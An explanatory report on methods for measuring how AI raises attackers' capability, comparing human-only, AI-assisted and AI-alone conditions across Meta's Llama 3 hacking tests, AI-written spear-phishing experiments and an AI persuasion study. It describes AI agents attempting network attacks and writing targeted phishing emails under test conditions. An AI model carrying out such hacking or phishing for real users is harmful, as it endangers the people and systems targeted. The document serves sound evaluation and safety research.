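# Measuring how AI changes attackers' capability by combining tests of AI agents with studies of human operators

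## What is being measured, and why it takes both kinds of test

An AI system can raise an attacker's capability in two ways. A person can use it as an assistant, asking it questions or having it write code and text, while deciding at every step what to do next. Or the person can give the job to an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools in repeated steps, and leave it to work with little or no help. Researchers measure the first with uplift trials, in which they set people a task, let some of them use AI, and compare the results. They measure the second with autonomy evaluations, in which they start an agent on a task and record how much of it the agent completes. Most of this research concerns computer hacking. Some covers phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and some covers biology, where the fear is that AI could help someone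 produce a dangerous pathogen.

AI developers want these measurements because they base decisions on them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what safeguards a model needs, and some of the framework's thresholds concern what people can do with a model while others concern what an agent can do alone. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same people could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The direct way to check this is to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. One way a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking is by being able, when given tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human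 intervention". OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level.

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as able to hack "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. The exact thresholds may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. An earlier edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used comparable language, setting a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic (2026) released a third version in February.

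Commitments that use words like "meaningful" and "significantly" still need a way to measure them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes companies for turning such commitments into tests with different tasks, scoring and reporting, so that nobody can compare the results. Governments also set requirements for evaluations. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations.

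### What each test consists of, and what it leaves out

Testers begin an autonomy evaluation by choosing a task whose outcome they can check. In hacking, this is often a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which finding a hidden text string proves success. They build an isolated computer environment for the task and connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. They write the opening instruction, set a limit on time, steps or money, and start the agent. They run the agent repeatedly on many tasks to measure its success rate.

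If an AI agent solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks, how much that matters for security depends on whether an ordinary attacker with a search engine would have solved 5 per cent of them or 55. The agent's success rate also doesn't show what would happen if a person worked alongside the same model and, for example, redirected it when it reached a dead end.

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the AI or to a control group that works on the same tasks without it. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose the AI might already be more skilled or more motivated, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure. The usual analysis compares people by assigned group, whether or not they used the AI, so it estimates the effect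 of offering access. The effect on those who used it is a separate quantity and can be larger.

The measured effect of AI is always relative to the tools the control group kept, and every control group has some technology. One of the sixteen experienced researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Before Copilot, programmers already had software that completed their lines of code. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is now awkward to reproduce because the search engines and office software a control group would use increasingly have AI built in.

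An uplift trial cannot show how well the AI would have done on its own. If the people with AI do badly, the trial gives the same result whether the model was too weak for the task or was strong enough but the participants asked it for the wrong things, ignored a correct answer, or stopped too early.

### Three conditions and three quantities

Someone who wants to separate the contribution of the AI from that of the person therefore needs results from three conditions on the same tasks, with the same scoring:

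- the human-only condition, H: a person without AI, but with the ordinary tools such a person would have;
- the AI-assisted condition, HA: a person of the same kind with access to the AI;
- the AI-alone condition, A: an AI agent run with minimal human input.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend all three as a minimum. They include the third because a person in the AI-assisted condition may score well just by passing on the model's answer.

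The same comparison has been used outside security. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies it to American-style bail decisions, in a trial that randomly assigned the cases in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk recommendation. Judges made every final decision, so the study had to estimate the AI-alone result statistically. The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Security researchers can get the AI-alone result more easily, at least in a test environment, because they can run the agent on its own.

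From the three results follow three quantities:

- uplift = HA − H, the change in a person's performance caused by access to the AI;
- operator contribution = HA − A, what the person directing the AI adds to the result of the AI alone;
- the best result an attacker can reach = the larger of HA and A.

The last of these rests on the fact that an attacker does not have to work with the AI. If the agent does better by itself, the attacker can start it and let it run. The attacker's available gain is therefore the larger of HA and A, minus H.

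Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without AI (H) solve 10 per cent of a set of tasks, people with AI (HA) solve 28 per cent, and the agent alone (A) solves 60 per cent. A researcher who ran only the uplift trial would report 18 percentage points of uplift. The operator contribution is 28 − 60, or −32 points, which means the people in this example make the AI less effective. The best reachable result is 60 per cent, so the available gain is 50 points, nearly three times the uplift measured in the trial. Uplift always equals (A − H) + (HA − A), which here is 50 − 32 = 18.

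The table sets this example beside two others, also invented.

| Invented case | H | HA | A | Uplift | Operator contribution | Available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, people hold it back | 10% | 28% | 60% | 18 points | −32 points | 50 points |
| Weak agent, people make it useful | 10% | 28% | 5% | 18 points | +23 points | 18 points |
| Strong agent, easy tasks | 55% | 58% | 60% | 3 points | −2 points | 5 points |

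An uplift trial cannot distinguish the strong agent that people hold back from the weak agent that people make useful, because H and HA are the same in both cases. The two call for different responses. With the weak agent, the danger depends on skilled people being willing to work with it, whereas the strong agent gives most of the capability to anybody able to start it. An autonomy evaluation alone cannot show how much the attacker gains. The strong agent scores 60 per cent on both the hard and the easy tasks, but the attacker gains 50 points on the hard tasks and 5 on the easy ones.

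The operator contribution can be negative, even though a person with an AI could in principle copy what the AI would have done alone. The person may not know that the model can do the whole job. They may have only a chat window where the agent had a full set of tools, or they may run out of time because they work more slowly than the agent. Some of these obstacles would disappear with experience, which attackers have good reason to gain.

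Taking the larger of the two averages can also understate the best result an attacker could get. Suppose the tasks in the main example come in two equally common types. The agent alone scores 90 per cent on the first and 30 on the second, while people with AI score 16 and 40. The averages are still 60 and 28, but an attacker who left the first type to the agent and worked on the second with its help would average 65. However, an attacker can match the AI-alone result only if they can obtain the model, scaffold and budget that the testers used, and get past any safeguards that the testers had switched off.

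### Competing meanings of "uplift"

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. The research organisation RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, including in harmless office work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has linked uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved. The paper prefers "treatment effect", the standard term in medicine and economics, because "uplift" presupposes that performance goes up. Paskov and colleagues keep the word but call it a misnomer for the same reason, since some trials have found no improvement. Here uplift always means HA − H, which can be zero or negative.

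Some documents also blur the line between helping attackers and replacing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, puts a model in the middle risk tier for hacking if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift". One way a model can do this is by automating attacks from beginning to end. Complete automation concerns A − H in the notation above, so a reader who took "uplift" as a request for an uplift trial would measure the wrong difference.

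Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as HA (the person and the AI together) divided by H (the person alone), so a value of 1 means no change. In the main example, uplift is 28 ÷ 10 = 2.8. They also define a synergy ratio, HA divided by the larger of H and A (the AI alone), which exceeds 1 only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the example it is 28 ÷ 60, or about 0.47. Some published studies report ratios and others report differences between group averages, as the comparison of biological and chemical studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows.

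Ratios let researchers compare studies that use different scoring scales, but they are easy to misread. A rise in the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent is a fivefold uplift and a gain of 4 percentage points, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is only a twofold uplift but a gain of 40 points. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite whether one person with AI succeeds or twenty do. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign that AI has made an incapable person capable. They may be right, but in a small study a single success could be luck. Percentage points are the safer default, provided the success rates appear next to them.

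### The human work inside "AI alone"

Every AI-alone result involves human work. Someone wrote the instruction that started the agent, and probably rewrote it after early failures. People also built the scaffold, chose its tools, set the budget and prepared the environment. That preparation may have included installing the agent's software and identifying its target, which a real attacker would have to arrange. OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "with the right tools and access", could cover much of this work.

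Elicitation is the researchers' term for trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and it can greatly affect test results in both directions. Weak elicitation makes an agent look less capable than it is, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. But elicitation by experts also puts expert knowledge into the AI-alone condition. If a professional hacker writes hints about the likely weakness into the prompt, part of the agent's success is due to the hacker.

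Results based on an agent's best run need careful interpretation. An agent that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten, assuming the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is useful to an attacker only if someone or something can identify the successful attempt. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the hidden string does this automatically. Where success is harder to recognise, a knowledgeable person has to review the ten attempts, so the result depends partly on that person's judgement. Failed attempts may also hurt the attacker by alerting the defenders.

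"AI alone" is best understood as the low end of a scale of human input, and testers need to record where on that scale their test fell: who wrote the prompt and with what expertise, what the scaffold provided, what information the agent received at the start, how often anyone intervened, how much compute the agent used, and how many runs produced the published number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts undisclosed prompts among the reporting failures in trials with people, and the case for disclosure is at least as strong when there is no human participant. The AI-assisted condition (HA) needs the same record, because a participant who types one sentence into an agent and then leaves it to work formally belongs to HA, but the result is very close to that of AI alone (A).

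### Whose performance, and how certain the number is

An average over all participants can hide how the gains are split between novices and experts, which can be the most important result. Suppose the 10 and 28 per cent in the main example come from a trial with 50 people in each group, half of them novices and half experts. Without AI, no novices and 20 per cent of the experts succeed. With AI, novices and experts might both reach 28 per cent, so novices gain 28 points and experts 8. Alternatively, novices might reach 4 per cent and experts 52, so novices gain 4 points and experts 32. The overall uplift is 18 points in both cases, but in the first AI has turned people who posed no threat into possible attackers, while in the second it has made existing attackers much more effective and added almost no new ones. For a threshold defined in terms of novices, like OpenAI's for biological weapons,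 only the novices' figure is relevant.

Skill with AI is also separate from skill at the task. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete newcomer to AI tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use them. An expert in biology may be a beginner with AI, or the reverse, so researchers need to measure the two skills separately. They also can't tell from scores alone how participants use these skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points along a task and observing how participants use the AI, instead of asking only whether uplift occurred. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends making studies of people working with AI a standard part of assessing hacking capability.

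Each of these numbers is uncertain, because another 50 people would have produced a somewhat different result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the measured value. If they repeated the study many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. In the invented trial, 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 14 of 50 with it. The measured uplift is 18 points, and a standard approximation gives an interval from about 3 to 33 points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helped, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. An interval that includes zero would not prove that AI made no difference. If it ran from −5 to 30 points, for example, a large uplift would remain possible.

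Uncertainty about the agent has a different source, the limited number of tasks. Testers can repeat a run hundreds of times without recruiting anyone, but a thousand runs on the same five tasks give little evidence of how the agent would perform on a sixth. Splitting the human participants by skill is necessary, but it makes the human results less certain, since halving the size of the groups widens an interval by a factor of roughly 1.4.

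## Meta's 2024 tests of Llama 3 with and without a human operator

In July 2024, Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), which reported security tests of its new language model, Llama 3 405B. The tests covered eight kinds of risk. For one, Meta employees tried to break into computers without the model and then with it. For another, the model tried to carry out an attack by itself. This was an early attempt by a developer to measure both how much a model helps human attackers and how well the same model attacks on its own.

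The Llama 3 models Meta tested are long superseded, so the 2024 scores are no guide to current systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as of April 2026 that make hacking far more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The design is still worth studying because Meta nearly had all three results a full comparison needs (people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone), and because other researchers could easily repeat its mistakes.

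### The study with employees

Meta advertised for volunteers in its internal interest groups. Of the 141 people who came forward, 97 were eligible, 85 had a session booked and 62 completed one. Meta classed 31 of the 62 as experts and 31 as novices based on their self-reported experience, such as professional work testing other organisations' defences, hacking competitions and certificates.

Each participant had one hour to gain full control of a target computer on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. They could use a search engine but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they had another hour to attack a second target, with both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. Meta gave them chat access to a version of the model without safety restrictions. The model had no connection to the target, so participants copied text back and forth. They could use the model as much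 as they liked or not at all.

Wan and colleagues divided the attack into four phases: finding out what services the target was running, finding a weakness, exploiting it to run commands as an ordinary user, and gaining full administrator control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead then checked their command histories and corrected the records.

The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. They could have completed at most 124 phases in each hour, so they went from about 26 to 31 per cent of the maximum. No novice gained full control of a target in either hour. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model than without it. Among people who reached the same phase in both hours, novices were on average 9 minutes 12 seconds faster per phase with the model, and experts were 1 minute 44 seconds faster.

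To judge whether chance could explain these differences, Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups finish a task and accounts for people who ran out of time. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, was 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts. Both are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

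Wan and colleagues published no confidence intervals, but the counts and the p-value allow a rough calculation. Novices completed phases about 1.25 times as fast in the second hour as in the first, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. The data are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a doubling. By the same approximation, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the true rate almost doubled. The real chance may have been lower, because the calculation treats every completed phase as independent, although the same few dozen people completed all of them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, researchers should make clear which effects their uplift studies are large enough to detect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects, but they don't say how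 large.

The participants' own opinions do little to fill the gap. In a survey after the session, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But participants' opinions of the model were almost unrelated to the time they had saved with it, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### The effect of always using the AI second

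Every participant worked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. The difference in results between the two hours therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed between them.

Three effects are involved. Let *u* be the effect of the model, *p* the effect of working on a second target rather than a first, and *d* the number of extra phases people complete on target A because it is easier than target B. Meta randomly gave half of each group target A first and the other half target B first. The change from the first hour to the second is then:

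- A first, then B with the model: *u* + *p* − *d*
- B first, then A with the model: *u* + *p* + *d*

The average of the two is *u* + *p*. Randomising the targets removed the difference in difficulty, but nobody used the model in the first hour, so no statistical analysis of these data can separate *u* from *p*.

The first hour could have helped or hurt people's performance in the second. People got used to the tools and the type of task, and may have learned techniques they could use again. But by the second hour they may have been tired, and Wan and colleagues mention that some may have been under time pressure because sessions ran into their scheduled meetings. The novices' seven extra phases could mean that practice added seven and the model nothing, that practice added fifteen and the model took away eight, or that tiredness took away five and the model added twelve. The fact that novices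 improved and experts didn't fits the idea that AI mainly helps beginners, but it also fits a practice effect, because beginners have the most to learn from an hour of practice.

All before-and-after studies without a comparison group have this weakness. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, which used this kind of design to evaluate a training programme in Thailand, claims only to describe how participants changed.

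One remedy is a crossover design, in which half the participants use the AI in the first session and the other half use it in the second. If *p* is the effect of practice and *u* is the effect of the AI, the change between sessions is *p* + *u* for people who get the AI second and *p* − *u* for people who get it first. Half the difference between the two changes is *u*, because the practice effect cancels out. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024), a study of a chatbot for drawing software diagrams, used a crossover for this reason.

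Crossovers have their own problem, called carryover. Someone who learns a technique from the AI in the first session still knows it in the second, when the AI is gone. If this raises their second score by *c*, their change is *p* − *u* + *c*, and the calculation gives *u* − *c*/2 instead of *u*, which understates how useful the AI was. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body before starting the next treatment. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that software researchers would need their participants to unlearn what they had learned. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3 per cent included carryover in their statistical model.

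For studies of AI assistance, separate groups are usually the safer design, with each person working either with the AI or without it. This requires a larger sample, because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. Meta used separate groups when it tested the same models for help with chemical and biological weapons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes that study, in which teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a fictional attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta first ran a preliminary study to check that its sample would be large enough. The main study found no significant uplift. For the hacking study, the numbers of volunteers, supervisors and Hack The Box accounts all limited the sample, which may explain why Meta had each person work twice. RAND later used separate groups for its own hacking trial.

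### Employees as stand-ins for attackers

All 62 participants were full-time Meta employees, and Wan and colleagues warn that they may not be representative of typical novice or expert attackers. The concern is greater for the novices, because Meta required every participant to be familiar with the Linux command line. It counted anyone who met that requirement but didn't qualify as an expert as a novice, whatever their job. The study therefore has little bearing on whether Llama 3 could help someone with no technical background.

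Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so every study of this kind relies on substitutes. Paskov and colleagues note that substitutes differ from attackers in their motives and constraints as well as their skills. A criminal who gets stuck can try again the next day, while an employee can give up at the end of the hour and go back to work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Being watched can also affect it. One participant in Meta's study wanted the observers to have the complete text of the model's long answers, so was reluctant to interrupt them and lost time waiting.

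Using staff volunteers is also a problem because their employer has an interest in the result. Meta sensibly did not tell participants which model they were using, but employees given an unnamed chatbot by Meta's own researchers could probably guess. Paskov and colleagues suggest not telling graders which results came from participants who had access to AI. Wan and colleagues do not report doing this, and their study lead decided which phases counted as complete.

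Meta concluded that the uplift was negligible for both groups and that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". The appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* is more cautious, acknowledging that the study's design does not allow sound conclusions about whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or some bias. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's main technical paper on the models, describes the result as "insignificant uplift", which a reader could easily take to mean that the effect was small.

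The evidence supports a position between these two. Practice probably helped people in the second hour, so the model probably contributed less than the measured gain, which favours Meta's reading. It is therefore unlikely that the model gave technically trained novices a very large benefit on easy targets within an hour, but the study cannot rule out a moderate one. It also did not test harder targets or longer use.

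### The model as attacker

For the autonomous test, Meta simulated a ransomware attack, in which criminals break into a network, lock the files and demand payment. Each run had its own cyber range, made up of a Windows server as the target and a Linux machine to attack it from. For 100 turns, the model wrote a command, the Linux machine executed it, and the output went back to the model as its next prompt.

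The model worked without human help during each run, but people had prepared its instructions beforehand. Meta tried three versions of the opening instructions and used the most successful, which was written for Windows targets and told the model to be aggressive. The instructions also included five leaked usernames and passwords, one of which was valid on the target. Wan and colleagues justify including them by saying that real attackers routinely use such lists.

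Meta completed 85 runs, 43 with Llama models (23 with the 405B and 20 with the 70B) and 42 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. The Llama models were good at the first phase, finding the target and the services it was running. They sometimes identified weaknesses but had trouble choosing the right way to exploit them, and every attempt at exploitation failed. They also failed to maintain access or do any damage, though Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo moved data around the network, which belongs to a later phase of an attack. None of the four models completed any of the actions Meta classed as high-risk.

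These results are less certain than they appear because other language models judged from the transcripts which actions had succeeded, and Wan and colleagues report that a judge model sometimes credited successes that hadn't happened. They also describe the method inconsistently, as a consensus of three judge models in one passage and as a single judge in another, which proposes a consensus as future work.

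Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low, but its runs show only that a simple agent built on the model performed badly. Meta used no advanced prompting techniques, extra tools or additional training, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker might do better by using them. They cite Naptime, a Google project whose scaffold improved results on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark by up to twenty times. Anyone can download and modify Llama 3, so attackers could attempt similar improvements.

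### Whether the two halves can be compared

Both halves used Llama 3 405B without safety restrictions, but they had little else in common.

| | Study with employees | Autonomous test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two easy Linux machines from a training site | One Windows server built by Meta |
| Information at the start | The target's address | Five leaked usernames and passwords, one valid |
| Limit | One hour per target | 100 turns |
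| Scoring | Four phases, checked by the study lead | More than 30 separate actions, judged by language models |
| Conditions | People without AI, people with AI | AI alone |

These differences make it impossible to calculate the operator contribution (HA − A). Novices with the model completed about 31 per cent of the possible phases, and Llama 3 70B completed more than half of the least sophisticated actions in the autonomous test. One figure cannot be subtracted from the other because a phase on an easy Linux machine and an action on a Windows server are different units.

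An employee commented that the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific ways to exploit a weakness. The agent had the same difficulty when it worked alone. This suggests that the model's own limits held people back when they used it through chat, though a single comment is weak evidence.

Meta could have tested this directly by connecting its agent to the two Hack The Box machines and scoring it on the same four phases. The test would have required no more volunteers, since Meta already had the model, the agent software and access to the targets. The result would have helped show whether the employees were working with a weak model or getting too little out of a stronger one.

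## Phishing emails written by experts, by AI and by both together

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) gave AI alone and people working with AI the same phishing task and scored them the same way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, published five months after Meta's tests, they sent people emails written by experts, by AI, and by AI with human editing, and counted how many recipients in each group clicked the link. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group.

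### Four kinds of email

The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups:

- The control group received a generic email, adapted from spam in the researchers' own inboxes, that advertised a paid research workshop.
- The expert group received an email offering research positions, which human experts had written using published advice on persuasion. Everyone in the group got the same text.
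- For the AI-alone group, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each recipient and wrote a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an individual email, and the software sent it without human review.
- For the AI-assisted group, the same software did the same work, but the researchers could correct the profile and the email before it went out.

The counts below follow from the published click rates. The intervals are calculated from these counts, because the paper gives errors only for differences from the control group.

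| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human editing | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The operator contribution, which is the AI-assisted click rate minus the AI-alone click rate, is about 2 percentage points, with an interval from −25 to 29. The same number of people clicked in both AI groups, so the difference comes only from one group having one fewer member. Another passage in the paper swaps the two group sizes, which would make the difference −2 points. On these numbers, human editing could have helped a lot, done nothing or done harm.

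The paper's claim that AI emails did 350 per cent better than the control emails depends on a weak control. The control email asked for $320 and, as printed in the paper, advertised a workshop starting in February 2024. The expert email gave a deadline in November 2024. If both went out at the same time, the control group received an offer that had expired months earlier.

The expert email is a better comparison, but in 11 of its 24 copies the link mistakenly covered the last 25 words of the email as well as the few words intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The difference could be chance, but the error may have raised the experts' score.

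### The operator's contribution in time and money

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what each method would earn a criminal. In their model, the expected profit from an email is the click rate, times the chance that a click leads to money (the conversion rate), times the payoff, minus the cost of the attacker's time and a few cents in fixed costs. They set the payoff at $136 and took low, middle and high conversion rates (0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent) from legitimate online marketing. They valued the attacker's time at the average hourly wage in the United States ($34.55) or Russia ($5.47).

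The table uses US wages and the middle rate. The cost per click is calculated from the paper's figures, and the hourly profit is what remains after paying the wage.

| | AI alone | AI with human editing | Operator contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 53.8% | 56.0% | +2.2 points |
| Human time per email | 1 min | 2 min 41 s or 4 min 24 s | at least 1 min 41 s more work |
| Cost per click | $1.16 | $2.85 or $4.61 | at least $1.69 more |
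| Profit per hour | $65.70 | $7.40 | −$58.30 |

The operator's editing raises the click rate slightly or not at all, and it clearly costs more than it brings in. Even if the 2-point gain is real, each additional click costs $45 to $91 of the editor's time, and a click is worth only about $3.20 in the model (2.35 per cent of $136).

The paper gives two editing times without reconciling them. The published profit of $7.40 an hour corresponds to about two and a half minutes per email. At 4 minutes 24 seconds, the same formula gives a loss of about $11 an hour.

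The answer also depends on what limits the attacker. Profit per hour is the right measure for a criminal with unlimited targets, but someone trying to get into one particular organisation has few targets and cares more about the success rate. If the 2-point gain is real, editing pays for itself once a successful attack is worth roughly $1,900 to $3,900. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this exception and cite the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

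Their comparison with human experts is less convincing. They count 30 minutes of expert work per recipient, which comes to about $32 per click, although all 24 recipients got the same email. Dividing a single half-hour among the 24 recipients gives about $1.35 per click, close to the AI's $1.16. The researchers argue, reasonably, that a shared email would not work on a larger and more varied list of targets. To time individual tailoring, they researched and wrote emails for four targets by hand, which took about 34 minutes each.

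People also worked on the AI-alone emails before the software started. The researchers compared several models and refined a prompt of more than 2,000 characters. Recipients had given their university and field when they signed up, which helped the agent find the right person. The researchers estimate that developing such a tool would take about 260 hours, or $16,120. An attacker would need 10,213 targets to recover that cost and break even, assuming Russian wages and the middle rate.

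### A study of targets, with hardly any attackers

The participants in this experiment were the targets of the phishing emails, whereas those in Meta's study were the people using the AI. The experiment measured how particular emails affected recipients, so its intervals reflect chance differences among recipients, not among attackers.

The study sampled very few attackers, and the expert result rests on one email. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that the human editing consisted of discussions between two of its authors. It covers the same 101 people and gives the same click rates, so it is not a replication.

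The two editors also changed very little. They altered the text of 48 per cent of the emails, about 12 of 25, and three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word, which leaves only about three emails with larger changes. The study's estimate of what an operator adds therefore covers only light copy-editing by two specialists. An operator who chose the story, or replied when a target wrote back, might contribute much more. A novice might make the emails worse. The study can't show how much AI improves an unskilled person's phishing, which is what matters for safety thresholds about novices.

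### Consent, clicks and filters

Telling people to expect phishing makes them more suspicious, so Heiding and colleagues told participants that they would receive targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards. A university ethics board approved the plan. Even so, participants had agreed to receive emails connected with a study, so they may have trusted an unfamiliar sender more than they normally would. Most were also students or researchers, for whom an offer of research work is unusually attractive. A click rate above 50 per cent is therefore unlikely to hold for the general public. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and the emails succeeded with 11 per cent of them.

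Researchers can avoid deceiving participants by telling them that the emails are fake, but the study then measures opinions instead of behaviour. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, did this with 180 American workers because a field test would have meant sending highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces. Each additional level of workplace detail led to a 28 per cent increase in the odds that participants said they would click. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, which suggests that an operator who knows the target's workplace could help by catching the AI's mistakes.

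Clicking a link is also often not enough to compromise a computer, because other defences check links and block automatic downloads, as *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In the 2024 experiment the link led to a survey, so the experiment didn't measure how many recipients would have entered a password. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), a study of about 9,000 university employees, also recorded who typed in login details, which is a stronger measure.

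The experiment also did not test the emails against a filter designed to catch them. The researchers rewrote the control email until ordinary email programs accepted it. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of 18 legitimate ones. A filter that good would stop most of these attacks, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that it would be usable, because its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

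### A larger field study

The largest recent comparison of AI and human spear phishing found a clear human advantage. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They had public information about 4,010 of the employees and randomly chose 100 of these for the expert-written emails. A senior researcher wrote to each of the 100 individually, spending five minutes reading about the person and two minutes writing. AI models used the same kind of information to tailor emails to another 3,310. Everyone else received a generic email.

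Recipients clicked on 24 per cent of the researcher's delivered emails (24 of 99) and 10 per cent of the AI's (330 of 3,177). The difference is about 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 22. Recipients clicked on about 4 per cent of generic emails, whether a person or an AI had written them.

This doesn't strictly contradict the 2024 result. In that study, the difference between AI alone and experts has an interval from −28 to 27 points, so the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of 14 points. The methods also differed. Czybik and colleagues used models that an attacker could run privately and did not try to get the best possible performance from them, so they call their result a lower bound. Their human author wrote a new email for each target. The employees had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click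 rate. The university's spam filter let all the emails through by arrangement, which probably raised the click rates.

The study didn't test AI emails edited by a person, so it can't measure the operator's contribution. It shows the same conflict between success and cost. The researcher needed about 29 minutes of work per click, while the AI needed about 30 cents of computing. At the researcher's rate, matching the AI's 330 clicks would take about 160 hours. One researcher wrote all the human spear-phishing emails, so another expert might have done better or worse.

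### AI against skilled persuaders

A much larger set of experiments did sample the people doing the persuading, though in lawful conversation rather than phishing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. It first appeared in June and has since been revised. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to.

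The AI changed opinions more than every group of humans did. It beat 132 ordinary people by 8.2 points, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, 56 elite debaters by 4.6 and 19 professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

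In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The Hackenburg preprint describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

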